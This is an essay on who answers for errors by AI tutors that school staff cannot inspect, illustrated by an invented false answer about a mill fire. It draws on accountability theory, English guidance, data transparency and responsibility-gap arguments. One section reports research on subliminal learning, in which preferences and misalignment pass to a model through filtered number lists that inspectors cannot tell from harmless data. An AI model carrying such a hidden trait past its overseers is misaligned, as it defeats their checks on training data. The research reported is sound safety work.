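# Accountability for AI systems that the responsible staff cannot inspect

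## How staff come to answer for AI systems they cannot inspect

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) follows historians who trace the word to financial book-keeping and date its mainstream use to the late twentieth century. Artificial intelligence strains this relation when an institution buys a system and the supplier does not disclose its training data, design or instructions. Teachers, clinicians and caseworkers still answer for what the system teaches or decides. An accountability gap exists when someone must account for an outcome but lacks the information or control to do so.

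In an invented example, a school district with 5,000 pupils buys an AI tutor, a chat program that answers pupils' questions and sets them exercises. The vendor rents the AI model inside the tutor from a larger company, the developer. Several thirteen-year-olds read in the tutor's answers that striking workers set fire to the town's mill in 1871, although the official inquiry had traced the fire to a boiler. Two families complain to the history teacher because hers is the name they know.

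### The chain from developer to pupil

Four things shape what a pupil reads on the screen. The model is the program that produces the tutor's words by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow the text it is given. It learned to do this from its training data, a very large body of writing. Where that writing contains errors, or almost nothing about a small town's mill, the predicted answer can be fluent and wrong. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before whatever the pupil types, for instance to keep answers short and encouraging. Pupils do not normally see it. An update is any later change to the model or the prompt. Because the tutor runs on the suppliers' computers, an update can change its answers overnight without anyone in the district installing anything.

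The parties in the example know different things and can change different things.

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What went into the training data; how it trained and tested the model | The model, and the date on which a new version replaces the old one |
| Vendor | The system prompt, any course material it added, the logs of conversations | The prompt, the filters, the course material, the choice of model |
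| District | The contract, the vendor's sales documents, the answers it saw in a trial | Whether to buy, renew or switch off; which year groups use the tutor |
| Teacher | The subject, the syllabus, her pupils, and whichever answers she happens to see | The task she sets and what she says in class afterwards |
| Pupil | The question typed and the answer on the screen | The wording of the question |

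The teacher knows enough history to tell that the answer is false but has no means of finding out why. The developer at the other end of this chain, who could investigate, has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

### What accountability consists of

Many writers on algorithms have adopted the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. As Johnson (2022) explains in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had governments in mind, but Johnson finds the same elements in a criminal trial, a consumer boycott, and a friendship in which one friend has given away the other's secret and must explain herself or lose the friendship.

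In the mill case, the teacher and the district are both actors, since organisations as well as people can owe accounts. The forum is the two families and, behind them, the head teacher and the school board, who may each want a different account.

The teacher can tell the parents which task she set, that the district had approved the AI tutor, and that its answer is wrong, but not why the tutor gave that answer. The parents also want to know how many other children read the same thing and whether it will happen again. The vendor holds the logs that would settle the first question, and nobody at the school can answer the second. Even without those answers, the parents may decide that she should have read the tutor's replies before the children did, or that she should never have set the task. She bears the consequences, perhaps a complaint on her file and a difficult year with two families,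 while the vendor learns of the matter through a support ticket, if at all.

Bovens's scheme describes settled practices, in which both sides agree that the actor owes an account. Johnson points out that newer practices often lack this agreement. She imagines a citizens' group that asks a factory what chemicals it releases into the local water, and a factory that refuses to answer because no law requires it to. She argues that it would be wrong to conclude that the factory is simply not accountable, because such demands are one way accountability comes into being. Parents who wrote to the tutor's vendor would be in the same position as the citizens' group, because the vendor's contract is with the district.

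The complaint also conflates two relations that Lechterman distinguishes using terms from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Agent accountability is owed by someone who has taken on a task to whoever delegated it, on the terms of their arrangement. Forensic accountability involves establishing who caused a bad event and who deserves blame for it, and the injured party has standing to demand it. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a vendor could meet every reporting clause in the district's contract without ever speaking to a parent.

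So far nothing settles who caused the false answer. Causal responsibility lies with whatever brought it about, which might be thin training data, an instruction to sound confident, a recent update or even the pupil. *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the Department for Education's set of training videos for school and college staff in England, warns that a question such as "Why do students struggle with maths?" carries an assumption that can steer the output. "Why did the strikers burn the mill?" would do the same by assuming that they burned it. The teacher contributed to the false answer by setting the task.

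Moral responsibility is a matter of deserving praise or blame, and philosophers disagree about whether accountability depends on it. On one prominent view, which Lechterman takes from Gary Watson, it makes sense to hold people to account only for what they are responsible for. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argues instead that responsibility is enough to make someone accountable but isn't required, since people also answer for a subordinate, a pet or a machine. Schools in practice follow Nissenbaum's view, and the teacher must answer for the tutor's history whether or not anyone could fairly blame her for it. There is a separate dispute, about the so-called responsibility gap, over whether anyone at all deserves blame in such cases.

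Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay for a harm or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. Writers on algorithms most often equate accountability with transparency, the disclosure of information. Johnson objects that disclosure always involves choosing what to leave out, and that the information must reach people in a form they can understand and use. Lechterman reports that when Reddit published code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. If the vendor gave the two families the tutor's system prompt, they could read it, but still nobody would have a duty to answer their questions about it.

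Lechterman sets two conditions for accountability. The parties must agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard, and the actor must be able to give that account. The history teacher does not meet the second condition, through no choice of her own. Even when both conditions hold, he argues, accountability can verify that conduct meets a standard but cannot supply the standard. The mill fire is an easy case because an inquiry settled the facts. If the tutor had told pupils that the strike was unjustified, parents would have disagreed about whether it had done anything wrong, and explanation and questioning could not have settled the matter. Lechterman still thinks formal procedures are worth having when people disagree about the standard, because they help to expose and discourage conduct that is egregiously wrong on any view.

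### Four barriers to an account

In the same 1996 paper, Nissenbaum named four features of computing that stop people from answering for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) re-examines them for systems that learn from data. All four are relevant to the tutor.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". When a large group builds a system, the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from where someone made the relevant decision. She was describing teams of programmers, software that depends on other software, and faults that might be in either the code or the hardware. Learned models extend the problem, because large companies now release trained models for general use, each built by many people, and smaller firms adapt them to particular uses. Cooper and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the gap between a general design and a specific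 use, and they accept that a developer who failed to specify what the model was for may be partly to blame. In the mill case, the developer may never have claimed that its model covered local history, and the vendor may never have asked whether it did.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the fault behind these harms as a solvable technical problem. Lechterman thinks better record-keeping would help in some cases, but that in others the chain of operations is too long or too tangled for anyone to separate the contributions. This disagreement is of limited importance to a school, because even if Cooper and colleagues are right, tracing the fault requires records that the developer and the vendor hold.

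A district that complained would probably meet the barrier of "bugs" first. In 1996 Nissenbaum objected that the industry treated software errors as a natural hazard, the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Learned models make this excuse more plausible, because some rate of error is part of how they work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer whose makers promise 94 per cent accuracy. The makers can describe every missed cancer as expected if the program meets that figure, and blame a bug if it falls short. The tutor's vendor could truthfully tell the district that language models sometimes produce false statements, without explaining what the tutor said about the mill.

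People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people have one explanation for an error, they tend to look less hard at the part humans played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Blaming the computer can shield staff as well as suppliers from accountability. A teacher who tells the parents that "the AI got it wrong" has named the immediate cause but hasn't explained why thirteen-year-olds were using the tutor to learn local history.

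The last barrier is that software companies keep their rights in a product but use terms of service, which customers accept with a click, to deny responsibility for what it does. The tutor's vendor might use a single contract to claim the system prompt as its property and disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of every answer the prompt helps produce.

Cooper and colleagues add that people may have to answer for harm they did not cause. A society may designate someone who has the money to pay, the capacity to explain or a senior position in the organisation, such as the official who procured the system. A classroom teacher has none of these, so she would not be chosen if the aim were to pick the person in the chain best placed to give an account.

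### How England's guidance assigns the responsibility

In England, the Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (October 2023) says that whoever produces a plan, policy or document keeps "professional responsibility" for its content and quality, whatever tools they used. Their organisation shares that responsibility. The paper also warns that a generative AI tool "may not have been trained on the English curriculum". An earlier version, *Generative artificial intelligence in education*, said that in many cases a tool "will not have been trained" on it. Staff are therefore responsible for whether the output fits a curriculum that the tool may never have been trained on.

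The Department for Education kept this position when it revised the paper again in August 2025. A minister, Olivia Bailey, was still citing the paper in April 2026, in a parliamentary answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). The Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), a government blog post for the public, says more simply that teachers may use AI to plan lessons or mark work, that they must check what it generates, and that "the final responsibility always rests with them and their school or college".

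The Department for Education acknowledges this opacity most openly in its training videos of May 2026. A presenter describes AI as a "black box" in which staff can see the input and the output "but not the process itself", and gives this as the reason humans must always review the output. Staff who choose to use generative AI are then "accountable and responsible". In the same video, Jane Waite, a research scientist at the University of Cambridge and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, places responsibility with "those who designed and developed the AI". She is arguing against treating a device as a person, and the two statements are compatible because a developer can be responsible for a system's design while a teacher is responsible for using it. Neither statement settles how to divide responsibility when the design causes an error and the use exposes a child to it.

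The policy paper leaves a similar gap, because it names the person and the organisation together without indicating how much responsibility falls on each. Johnson quotes a principle resembling the Department's from the US Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists: institutions should be responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. That principle places the burden on the institution. An individual teacher's position is different because she has much less power to refuse a product or press a supplier for answers.

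The most direct criticism came in June 2025, a week after the Department published an earlier set of support materials. In *The DfE’s new materials dangerously underplay AI’s risks*, Rycroft-Smith and Macey argued that the Department had acknowledged some of the risks only superficially, and had thereby transferred responsibility for the practical and ethical consequences of AI to schools and teachers. They compared this to the carbon footprint, an idea they said companies invented to shift responsibility from organisations to individuals. They wanted the Department to explicitly allow schools and teachers to opt out of AI altogether.

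That request shows a weakness in the official wording. The 2026 training makes staff accountable if they *choose* to use AI, but the district chose the tutor, not the history teacher. Rycroft-Smith and Macey also observe that suppliers often build AI into existing systems without the users' knowledge, in which case nobody on the staff has chosen to use it.

One reader replied beneath their article that the benefits for workload and pupils' results are too large to dismiss. That is an argument for using the tools, but it does not settle who answers for them. A better reply is that teachers have always answered for materials they did not make, and no one expects them to inspect how a publisher commissions its textbooks. The Department for Education's training advises teachers to take the same care with AI output as with a downloaded worksheet, which they would check or adapt before giving it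 to a class. To answer for a worksheet, a teacher needs to know her subject and her pupils, and she knows both. The Department also makes suppliers responsible, in the January 2026 version of its *Generative AI* standards for product safety, for assuring that companies further up the chain meet the requirements. If staff could refer every complaint to a vendor, parents would lose the one person who has to listen to them.

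The reply is sound for worksheets. But Rycroft-Smith and Macey are right that accountability without a right to refuse is unfair to the teacher, and the comparison with a worksheet assumes that she has read the material before her pupils do.

The guidance includes little about the people teachers answer to, such as parents, who cannot ask about a teacher's use of AI if they do not know about it. BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reported that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, called the Department for Education's training materials an important step forward but expected teachers to want clarity on how to tell parents where they had used AI.

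### Tools for teachers and tools for pupils

A teacher-facing tool produces material for a member of staff. With Aila, a lesson assistant from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, a teacher asks for a quiz or a lesson plan, reads the draft, corrects it and takes the result to class. According to the Education Hub, teachers report that it saves them three to four hours of planning a week. If a draft from such a tool blamed the strikers for the mill fire, the history teacher could catch the error before any pupil saw it. If she missed it, she could still give the parents a fairly complete account with little need to explain how the model works. She could tell them that she had read the worksheet and overlooked a false sentence, and give them a corrected version.

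A student-facing tool sends its output straight to the pupil. The tutor writes a new answer to each question, and the teacher sees it afterwards or never. If every pupil in the district had one conversation with it a week, staff would have 5,000 transcripts a week to read. The Department's central sentence fits this situation badly because it concerns documents and the people who produce them, and a child's conversation with a chat program is not a document that any employee produced.

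For pupils' use, the official texts rely instead on permission and supervision. According to the Education Hub, schools decide whether pupils may use AI, and those that allow it need close supervision, tools with filtering and safety features, and attention to age limits. The Department for Education's 2026 training tells staff to follow their organisation's list of permitted tools, particularly for student-facing ones, and warns that most freely available tools are probably unsuitable for pupils. Parents also appear to distinguish between use by staff and use by pupils. The training cites a 2025 survey by the charity Parentkind in which only 12 per cent of parents thought lessons should involve AI. It also reports that parents are comfortable with teachers using AI for administrative work but much less comfortable with pupils using it directly, especially without supervision.

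When the teacher uses a worksheet, she answers for every sentence, as an editor does. When she uses the tutor, she can reasonably answer for the task she set, for how she supervised it and for correcting the record once she knew about the mill. The district answers for buying the product and giving it to thirteen-year-olds. Neither can answer for the tutor's sentence as the author of a worksheet could. The product's label does not determine how much the teacher answers for. If the vendor let her read and approve the tutor's account of the fire before the lesson, and the tutor kept to it, she would answer for every sentence of that account, as she does with a worksheet.

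## What cannot be inspected, and what inspection would show

The history teacher cannot explain the tutor's account of the mill fire because she cannot see how the tutor works, and she might not understand it if she could. Jenna Burrell separates three sources of this opacity in *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. First, companies and governments deliberately keep some workings secret. Second, some workings are open to view but make sense only to people with technical skills. Third, the way a machine-learned model works, and its scale, can leave even a specialist with full access unable to explain it.

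A contract can give the district access to secret information if the vendor has it. The district could make access to the system prompt and conversation logs a condition of purchase. It could not get the training data that way, because the vendor rents the model and has probably never seen the data. Staff training can fix a lack of skill, and only one employee, not every teacher, would need to be able to read a system prompt and a test report. Only research can make the model itself less opaque, and so far it has done so only for narrow questions.

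Developers also lack some of this information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined ten of the largest developers, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that the ICO found many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their own training data contained personal information. Contract terms requiring disclosure can't give the responsible staff information that the developer lacks.

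### The layers of the tutor

The training data and the system prompt are only two of the layers behind the sentence about the strikers. After the main training, the developer, and sometimes the vendor, tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to pupils' questions. Both stages adjust the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine which words it is likely to produce. The vendor then adds the system prompt, filters that block unsuitable questions or replies, and reference documents, such as a textbook chapter, that the tutor can look up while it answers. The version identifies which combination of these was running on a given day. The outputs are the tutor's answers.

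| Layer | Who can see it | What it could show about the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Whether any document blames the strikers, and whether any mentions the inquiry |
| Later tuning | Whoever did it | Whether the examples favoured confident answers over admissions of ignorance |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Nothing to a reader; something to researchers who run experiments on them |
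| System prompt | The vendor, and the district if its contract says so | Whether an instruction discouraged the tutor from saying that it did not know |
| Reference documents | The vendor, and the district if it supplied them | Whether the tutor had a correct account of the fire to draw on |
| Filters | The vendor, and the developer for its own | Whether any check on accuracy existed, and whether a filter cut out part of the answer |
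| Version | The developer and the vendor | Whether the combination that produced the answer is still in use |
| Outputs | The pupil, the vendor through its logs, and staff if the product lets them | What the pupils read, and how many of them read it |

The vendor needs only the outputs in its logs to tell the two families how many other children read the answer. To predict whether it will happen again, the vendor has to know which version gave the answer and put the pupils' questions to the current version many times. A single repeat would prove little, because language models' outputs are usually partly random. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford University's AI Index, adds that outputs may also vary with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, which makes faults hard to reproduce. The vendor can do all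 of this without the training data. The data, the tuning and the weights are relevant to why the tutor blamed the strikers, which matters most to whoever has to repair it.

The system prompt is the easiest hidden layer to inspect because it is ordinary prose that district staff could read in minutes. If it contained an instruction for the tutor to always give a direct answer, the district would have found a likely contributor to the error, and the vendor could delete the instruction the same day.

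The weights are much harder to inspect. A teacher who downloaded them would see a file of numbers. Most buyers cannot download them at all, because the most common form of release among the models that the AI Index tracked in 2025 was through an API, an online service that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Help Net Security notes that buyers who cannot see a product's training or design have to judge it by its observed performance and its documentation.

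### How long the training data would take to read

Suppose the developer gave the district all the text the model had learned from. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The tutor is invented and has no real token count, so the calculation below assumes 15 trillion tokens, 0.75 words per token, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

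- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes
- 45 billion minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year = about 86,000 years

This reader never sleeps. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take 375,000 people a year.

A published count gives a smaller total, but one still too large for anyone to read. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the data behind one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, at 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. On the same assumptions, reading it all would take about 26,000 years.

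Inspectors therefore sample, summarise or search. A random sample shows what the data mostly consist of, such as the share that is in English or from textbooks, but it is bad at finding anything rare. If 40 of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents mentioned the mill fire, a random sample of a million documents would have roughly a one in 80 chance of including any of them.

A summary describes the collection as a whole. Since January 2026, California has required developers to provide a "high-level summary" that covers such things as the sources or owners of the data, when the data were collected and any use of machine-generated text, as Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains. The district might learn from a good summary that the model was trained on little local history, which would be a reason to supply its own reference documents, but it would learn nothing about the mill. Search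 is the most useful of these methods for a complaint about one sentence, because the complaint provides the words to look for.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches OLMo's training data for phrases from the model's answers. It uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This lets a computer find a phrase without scanning trillions of tokens, much as a reader finds a name in a telephone directory.

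When a user asks for a trace, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word somewhere in the data. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, choosing those least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks all the documents by relevance to the question and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds. The documents were often only loosely related to the answer. Another language model graded their relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document averaged 1.82.

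If the vendor had built the tutor on OLMo, the history teacher could run such a search herself. In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool displayed documents containing the same words, most with the original web address. A search on the mill might turn up a page accusing the strikers. She could show that page to the parents, and the vendor could give the tutor the inquiry's findings to counter it. If the search returned only stock phrases from accounts of other strikes, that would suggest, but not prove, that the model lacked information about this strike and generated a claim typical of such accounts.

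Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. The tool also misses any source that makes the same claim in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on code whose variables and functions the researchers had renamed.

OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* attributes this to the fact that every changed name interrupts the match, and longer passages contain more names. The search would probably fail in the same way if a model retold history in its own words.

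To show that a document caused an answer, someone has to show that the model would have answered differently without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document, which no developer would do for one complaint. Influence functions instead estimate which training examples mattered most to an answer, using gradients, the calculated adjustments that each example makes to the weights. Liu and colleagues think this method requires too much computation for trillions of tokens.

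Researchers can check tracing methods only where they already know what the model was trained on. *TRAK* (2023) describes one such test, called fact tracing. Researchers tune an existing model on a collection of abstracts, note which facts it gets right only after tuning, and check whether a tracing method can pick out the abstracts that state those facts. Even here, a high score means that the method found documents stating the fact, which may not be the documents that changed the model's answer.

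### Harmless-looking data that pass on a trait

Search and tracing depend on an inspector recognising the right text when they find it. Experiments on subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, show that an inspector could find the text and fail to recognise it.

Cloud and colleagues start with an ordinary language model and give one copy a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. They ask this copy to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then tune a second, unaltered copy on the remaining lists. When they ask the second copy to name its favourite animal, it may choose the cat far more often than before, although it was tuned only on numbers. The researchers also used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and besides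 preferences they passed on misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that the makers did not intend. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed between 23 and 38 per cent of the data in their number experiments, so the trait survived substantial filtering.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) is an independent reproduction that used three publicly available models and added politicians and actors to the list of preferences. Each source copy produced 30,000 replies, of which the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. For comparison, they tuned a control copy on numbers from a model with no special preference. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control copy named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the copy tuned on numbers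 from a source copy that preferred Trump named him in about 78 per cent.

van der Weijden and colleagues also looked for the trait in the numbers themselves. For a preference for pandas, they trained a simple statistical classifier to separate the source copy's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. An inspector with every example on the desk and that classifier to help would have passed the data as harmless.

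The effect is uneven, however. In the same reproduction, Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after tuning on numbers from sources that favored those animals, and a model from Mistral hardly changed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a common tuning method that needs little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When they tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

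They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers before tuning, and in up to 50.4 per cent when the researchers used Qwen's standard system prompt in both tuning and testing. The figure was 12.9 per cent with the same tuning but no system prompt in testing. A vendor that wrote its own prompt might therefore suppress a trait without knowing that the model had it. The effect is most consistent when both copies come from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which some traits passed between different models.

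Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the mill fire error. The experiments transferred preferences and dispositions, and a shortage of local history in the training data would explain the error more simply. But the experiments refute the general claim that anyone who can see the data can foresee the behaviour. Testing for a suspected trait would not be a complete safeguard, because related traits can also transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a source's preference often raised the copy's preference for similar colours.

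The inspector would have learned more from a record of where the numbers came from than from the numbers themselves. A note that a model told to love Trump had generated them would have been enough to alert the inspector. Such records matter because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the fullest measure of what developers make public. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like the one inside the tutor, that other products build on. The index's third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) described it in October 2026.

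*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator requires companies to disclose their five largest sources of licensed data, and another requires the standard system prompt for at least one product. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and every company could contest its result.

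| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 91 revised or new |

Companies remain least open about their training data. On average, they earned 31 per cent of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15 per cent for describing its properties, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 earned no points on properties, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models a vendor might well rent. IEEE Spectrum's *Top AI Shops Fail Transparency Test* reported that scores on data were also low in the first edition, when one model scored 60 per cent and no other scored above 40.

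Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose information about their data, and that some developers may regard their investments in computing as a competitive secret. Disclosure is still possible under these pressures, since IBM earned every point in both data categories and 95 overall. xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest overall scores, at 14 each.

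The drop from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the researchers made many indicators stricter and added 55 new ones, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about its figures, including Meta's fall from 60 to 31. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because companies could submit previously unpublished information for the first time that year. Still, there are signs that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, reported the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but no longer does. Fourteen of the 19 companies the researchers approached in 2024 submitted a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025.

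For a school district, some of the less prominent indicators matter as much as the average. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six do not explain how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder for a vendor to know which version its product uses. Seven disclose which other models theirs derive from, a record that would have shown where the numbers in the subliminal learning experiments came from. None discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so a district cannot tell whether a high score in a sales document reflects ability or questions the model had already seen. The Index covers only developers, so it has no comparable score for the tutor's vendor, which controls the system prompt, the reference documents and the filters.

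### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether fuller disclosure would bring accountability. They observe that people sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they can understand and govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and ask whether anyone can really open a "black box" and whether opening it would be enough.

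The tutor gives reason to doubt both that visibility brings knowledge and that knowledge brings control. Anyone can see published weights, but a teacher can learn nothing from them, and the number lists that carried a liking for Trump were misleading even though they were visible. Even if a search proved that the tutor had learned its story from a handful of web pages, the district could not take down the pages or retrain the model. It could ask the vendor to add the inquiry's report to the reference documents, but the vendor could decline.

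Defenders of disclosure can reply that it also serves people other than the teacher. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, write that copyright holders could check whether developers had respected their wishes, privacy watchdogs could look for sensitive data, and researchers could study what the models were trained on. The paper also shows that disclosure is feasible. Four of the five published data summaries it assessed met the standard of the European Union's AI Act, including some from small teams. The leading developers had published none by March 2026.

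The research on subliminal learning supports this reply, because what outsiders could find out depended on what the companies let them access. Nief and colleagues could experiment on Qwen because its weights are public. When they switched on the added numbers only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the system prompt, they still got most of the effect, which showed where in the model's processing the trait took hold. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original paper's main experiments, because OpenAI no longer offers its service for tuning those models.

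Disclosure is therefore worth having because specialists can use it, even if most teachers never open a file. But it helps a school only indirectly, because specialists study faults that affect many users, and few will ever look into a fire in one town's mill. Ananny and Crawford's doubt about governing is therefore more serious for the district. It also applies in reverse, because the district can switch off the tutor based on the pupils' transcripts, without any explanation of the model.

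## Whether someone can be responsible for what they could not know

The history teacher has to answer to the two families, but whether she deserves blame is a separate question. According to a well-known philosophical argument, nobody deserves blame in cases like hers. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where an AI system contributes to a harm and no person can fairly bear moral responsibility for it.

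### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, who worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Few people noticed the article at first. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023).

Matthias begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, which gives the operator control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it. The manual may be unwritten. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes society holds no one responsible and shares the cost, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle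 in a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can answer that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted the delay. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He asks whom a court should try if such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and he rejects the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. Together the two articles give this argument:

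1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who use a learning system lack that control and that knowledge.
3. The people who made the system could not foresee or control what it would do.
4. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

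Matthias supplies most of the first three steps, and Sparrow supplies the fourth. Matthias thinks that people will not give up such machines, so morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using the weapons would be wrong.

### The premises applied to the tutor

Almost everyone agrees that responsibility requires control and knowledge, but philosophers state the requirement in different ways. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, lists three conditions: the agent controlled her action, the action caused the outcome, and she met an epistemic condition, which concerns what she knew or believed. A hotel guest who switches on a light and sets off a short circuit is not responsible for it, because she could not have known it would happen. The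 history teacher controlled the task she set, and it contributed to the false answer, so she needs the same excuse, that she could not have foreseen it.

Beckers first describes the epistemic condition loosely, as whether the agent should have been able to foresee the outcome. His later general definition is stricter and requires that she actually believed another action would have kept her from being responsible. The difference matters in an institution because an official who bought the tutor without ever wondering whether it made mistakes would be responsible under the loose version but not under the stricter one. The stricter version therefore favors the least curious officials. The loose version is a better standard for people who choose products on behalf of children.

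The teacher could not see or steer what the tutor told each pupil. Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's output, but rejects the idea because his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places that have no expert. A tutor is likewise worth buying for the hours when no teacher is sitting beside the pupil. Although neither the teacher nor the district controlled what the tutor wrote, they had a good deal of control over whether children would read it. The teacher could have set a different task, and the district could have declined to buy the tutor or switched it off.

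The district resembles Sparrow's commanding officer, who sends a weapon into battle without choosing its targets. Sparrow accepts that if the weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer is responsible for using it, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells. He excuses the officer only when the machine really makes its own choices. The tutor is unpredictable, but nobody needs to believe it chose to blame the strikers. By Sparrow's reasoning, then, the district is responsible for the risk it took.

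Matthias gives two reasons for thinking that makers cannot foresee what a learning system will do. The first is that a neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly, so people can discover its behaviour only by testing it. This applies to the tutor, which runs on a neural network. The second is that some machines, such as the lift, keep learning while they work and have to make mistakes to learn. A language model normally does not learn while pupils use it. It changes when the developer or the vendor changes it, and either company can test the new version first, which the lift's manufacturer could not do.

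Both philosophers still leave the makers some responsibility. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers of its lifts might be responsible for selling them. Sparrow thinks that once makers have told a buyer about a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon anyway. On that view, the vendor could avoid responsibility by saying that the tutor sometimes makes mistakes. But that is true of every language model and does not help a buyer decide anything. The district could have acted on a warning that the tutor was unreliable on local history.

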